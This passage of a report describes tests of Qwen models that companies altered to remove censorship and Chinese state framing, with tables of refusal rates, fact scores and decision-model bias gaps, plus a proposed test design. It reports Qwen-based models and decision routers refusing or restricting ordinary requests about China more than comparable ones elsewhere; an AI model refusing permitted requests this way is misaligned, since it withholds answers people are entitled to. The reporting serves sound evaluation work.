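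Compression could bring refusals back because it rounds the weights. If the permitted values are 0.004 apart, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.002, which may be more than Perplexity's training had moved it. Most of these errors cancel out across billions of weights, so the model keeps its general abilities. But if the training made an accurate answer only slightly more likely than a refusal, a small change could make a refusal more likely again. The study did not test this explanation.

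The result concerns one altered model and one kind of compression, so it does not mean that every compressed copy will start refusing again. But developers who remove a control need to test the copy that users will run, especially if people will download the model to run at home, since they often choose compressed copies.

### Tests of altered Qwen models

In October and November 2026, three companies published results for Qwen models that they had altered themselves:

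| Company and original model | Questions | What counted as a failure | Before (per cent) | After (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 | Censored answer | 86.7 | 3.5 |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | Censored or party-aligned answer | 89.8 | 2.8 |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 500 | Censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| Nous Research, Qwen3.8-27B | 803 | Adopts the Chinese state's account | 22 | 0.9 |

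Every reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but the rates can't be compared across rows because the companies used different questions and standards. Interpretic and Nous started from the same Qwen model, yet one found a problem in 87 per cent of its answers and the other in 22 per cent.

Interpretic tested the original and edited models on the politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, asking them only in Chinese. The original model censored 98 of 113 answers and the edited model censored four (95 per cent Wilson interval about 1 to 9 per cent). Using a published set prevented Interpretic from picking questions that suited its edit. But according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the company did not name its judge model or say whether a person had checked any of the scores. Interpretic described its method only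 as a "targeted weight edit" and published no paper or code. It also warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, so the edited model may have given more than four bad answers.

Hirundo wrote its own benchmark, CCPC-500, and altered its models by "behavioral unlearning", further training meant to remove one behaviour and preserve the rest. The two Qwen models started from very different rates, so a coding model may not be as restricted as a general one. Hirundo also found that the altered Qwen3-Coder produced working programs about as often as the original on ten coding tasks. This suggests that the model kept its coding ability, but it doesn't show whether its answers to other questions became less accurate.

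On 2 October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported another analysis of Qwen, which found that the model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. This may be Hirundo's test of Qwen3.6, which Luria places in the same month, but the matching date and subject do not establish this. CBS also wrote in its summary that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The honesty experiments by Casademunt and colleagues are evidence against that explanation for the Qwen models they tested.

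### Facts and framing in Arete-27B

Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the most informative of these tests, because it scores facts and framing separately. Nous, an American company that adapts open-weight models, used a model called Inkling as the teacher. The 803 test prompts came from English-language laws, news and research reports, and covered subjects such as free expression, surveillance, education and the environment. This wider range probably explains much of the difference from Interpretic's starting rate.

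Each prompt has two to four required facts. A judge model, Grok 4.7, recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. An answer scored 5 if it stated all of them and 0 if it contradicted any, with other combinations in between. The judge separately recorded whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account, and had to quote the phrase that showed it. Merely reporting the official position did not count. Some of the results were:

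| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Adopts the official account (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15 |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22 |

With Gemma as the unrelated control, Arete retains only about 2 per cent of Qwen's excess official framing. Its improvement in facts is smaller, covering about two-fifths of the distance from Qwen to the teacher. GLM 5.3 stated slightly more of the facts than Arete but adopted the official account far more often, so a test of facts alone would have wrongly ranked it above Arete. Gemma, by contrast, missed many facts but rarely adopted the official account.

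Nous removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, which prevents Arete from repeating memorised answers. But it designed both the training and the test around the same idea of what was wrong with Qwen, so Arete may do less well on subjects Nous did not consider.

Nous also says it wanted to "reinforce Western values", and its propaganda score covers only the Chinese state. A model that had learned to excuse abuses by Western governments could get a perfect score. Matched questions on topics such as American surveillance would show whether the training made the model more candid in general or gave it a different bias.

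A much smaller test suggests that other attempts on the same Qwen model have worked less well. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* reports that an adapter raised the number of acceptable answers to 18 questions about China from 10 to 12. An adapter trained for the previous Qwen generation did equally well. The model also passed two questions on safety and three on ability both before and after, but five questions could detect only a complete breakdown, not a moderate loss.

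### Patched decision models

Hirundo later applied its method to decision models, which companies use for choices such as whether an AI system should respond to a request. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of 17 such models built on Qwen. The tests used 496 pairs of requests, each with one request about China and one about a comparable event, person or group elsewhere. The table gives the referent gap in restriction scores, which run from 0 to 100.

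| Decision model | Original gap | Gap after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router's d3 | 23.1 | 9.7 |
| Perplexity's pplx-decider-v1.2 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| AutoTrust-Decider-Pro-27B | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Cloudflare's clef | 10.1 | 4.5 |

All four use Qwen3.8-27B, but d3's original gap was more than twice clef's. Leybovich says the bias comes from Qwen and not from the vendors' own data. The patch changed only the Qwen part of each model and reduced the gap in all of them, which supports the view that Qwen contributes to the bias. The differences between vendors suggest that their own training or setup matters too. The clearest case is two models based on Qwen3.5-2B, which had original gaps of 1.3 and 11.0 points.

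How much remains after the patch depends on the control. OpenAI's decision model had a gap of −0.2 points on these pairs. With that as the control, Perplexity's patched model retains about 31 per cent of its excess:

(4.8 − (−0.2)) / (16.0 − (−0.2)) = 5.0 / 16.2 ≈ 31 per cent

Using Google's decision model, which had a gap of 5.1 points, as the control gives a retained share of about −3 per cent. Depending on the control, the same result can support a claim that nearly a third of the bias remains or that none does, so reporting both controls is fairer than choosing one.

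No model lost more than about half a point of accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests. Hirundo also reports that the models still blocked harmful requests, and that no model's rate of wrongly blocking safe requests rose by more than 2 points.

The patch created some asymmetry in the other direction. In 303 new cases, a patched model blocked the request about another place but allowed the one about China. Hirundo found that the original model had blocked both requests in 298 of these cases, so the patch had lifted only the restriction on the request about China. An average gap can hide such cases because they offset pairs in which the old bias remains.

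### The return of the original lean

In his comparison for Vals AI, Ozerov found that some fine-tuned Qwen models leaned less towards China and endorsed official positions less often than the originals, but that the original lean "can still creep out". His results are a useful check on the companies' figures because he was not testing his own product.

Several conditions could bring out a control that remains after alteration. The training examples may have covered only some subjects, or been mostly in English. A system prompt that mentions mainland China may lead to answers that an ordinary test would not produce. Language is a particular risk. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the unaltered Qwen3 models in May 2025 and found the strongest censorship in Chinese, some in English and inconsistent censorship in Finnish. Testing an altered model only in English could therefore miss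 censorship that remains in Chinese. Interpretic tested its edit in Chinese, but its result is little evidence of whether the edit also works in English or Japanese.

### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would give the same paired questions to the original model, the altered version and at least two unrelated control models. It would score refusals, factual accuracy and official framing separately, and people would check a sample of the judge model's decisions. Someone other than the developer should choose some of the topics, because a fixed list can omit the same topics as the training did. Rager and colleagues' program would help find remaining refusals, but not steered answers.

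The test should cover Chinese, English and at least one other language that the model's users speak. It should use the exact version they will run, including any compression and system prompt. Rewording the questions and continuing a conversation for several turns would show whether the change persists in ordinary use.

Tests of ability and safety need to be large enough to detect a modest loss. If two models each answer about 80 per cent of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a loss of 2 points could go unnoticed. The safety test should also separate political questions from requests that any careful model should decline, so that nobody mistakes a general loss of caution for greater openness.

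Independent testing matters because the other companies, as with Hirundo, gain from good results. Interpretic and Nous promote models they have modified, and Perplexity used R1 1776 in its own product. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Interpretic's measurements. Nous has made its results easier to replicate by publishing Arete's weights, its training data and the full test, including the judge's instructions.
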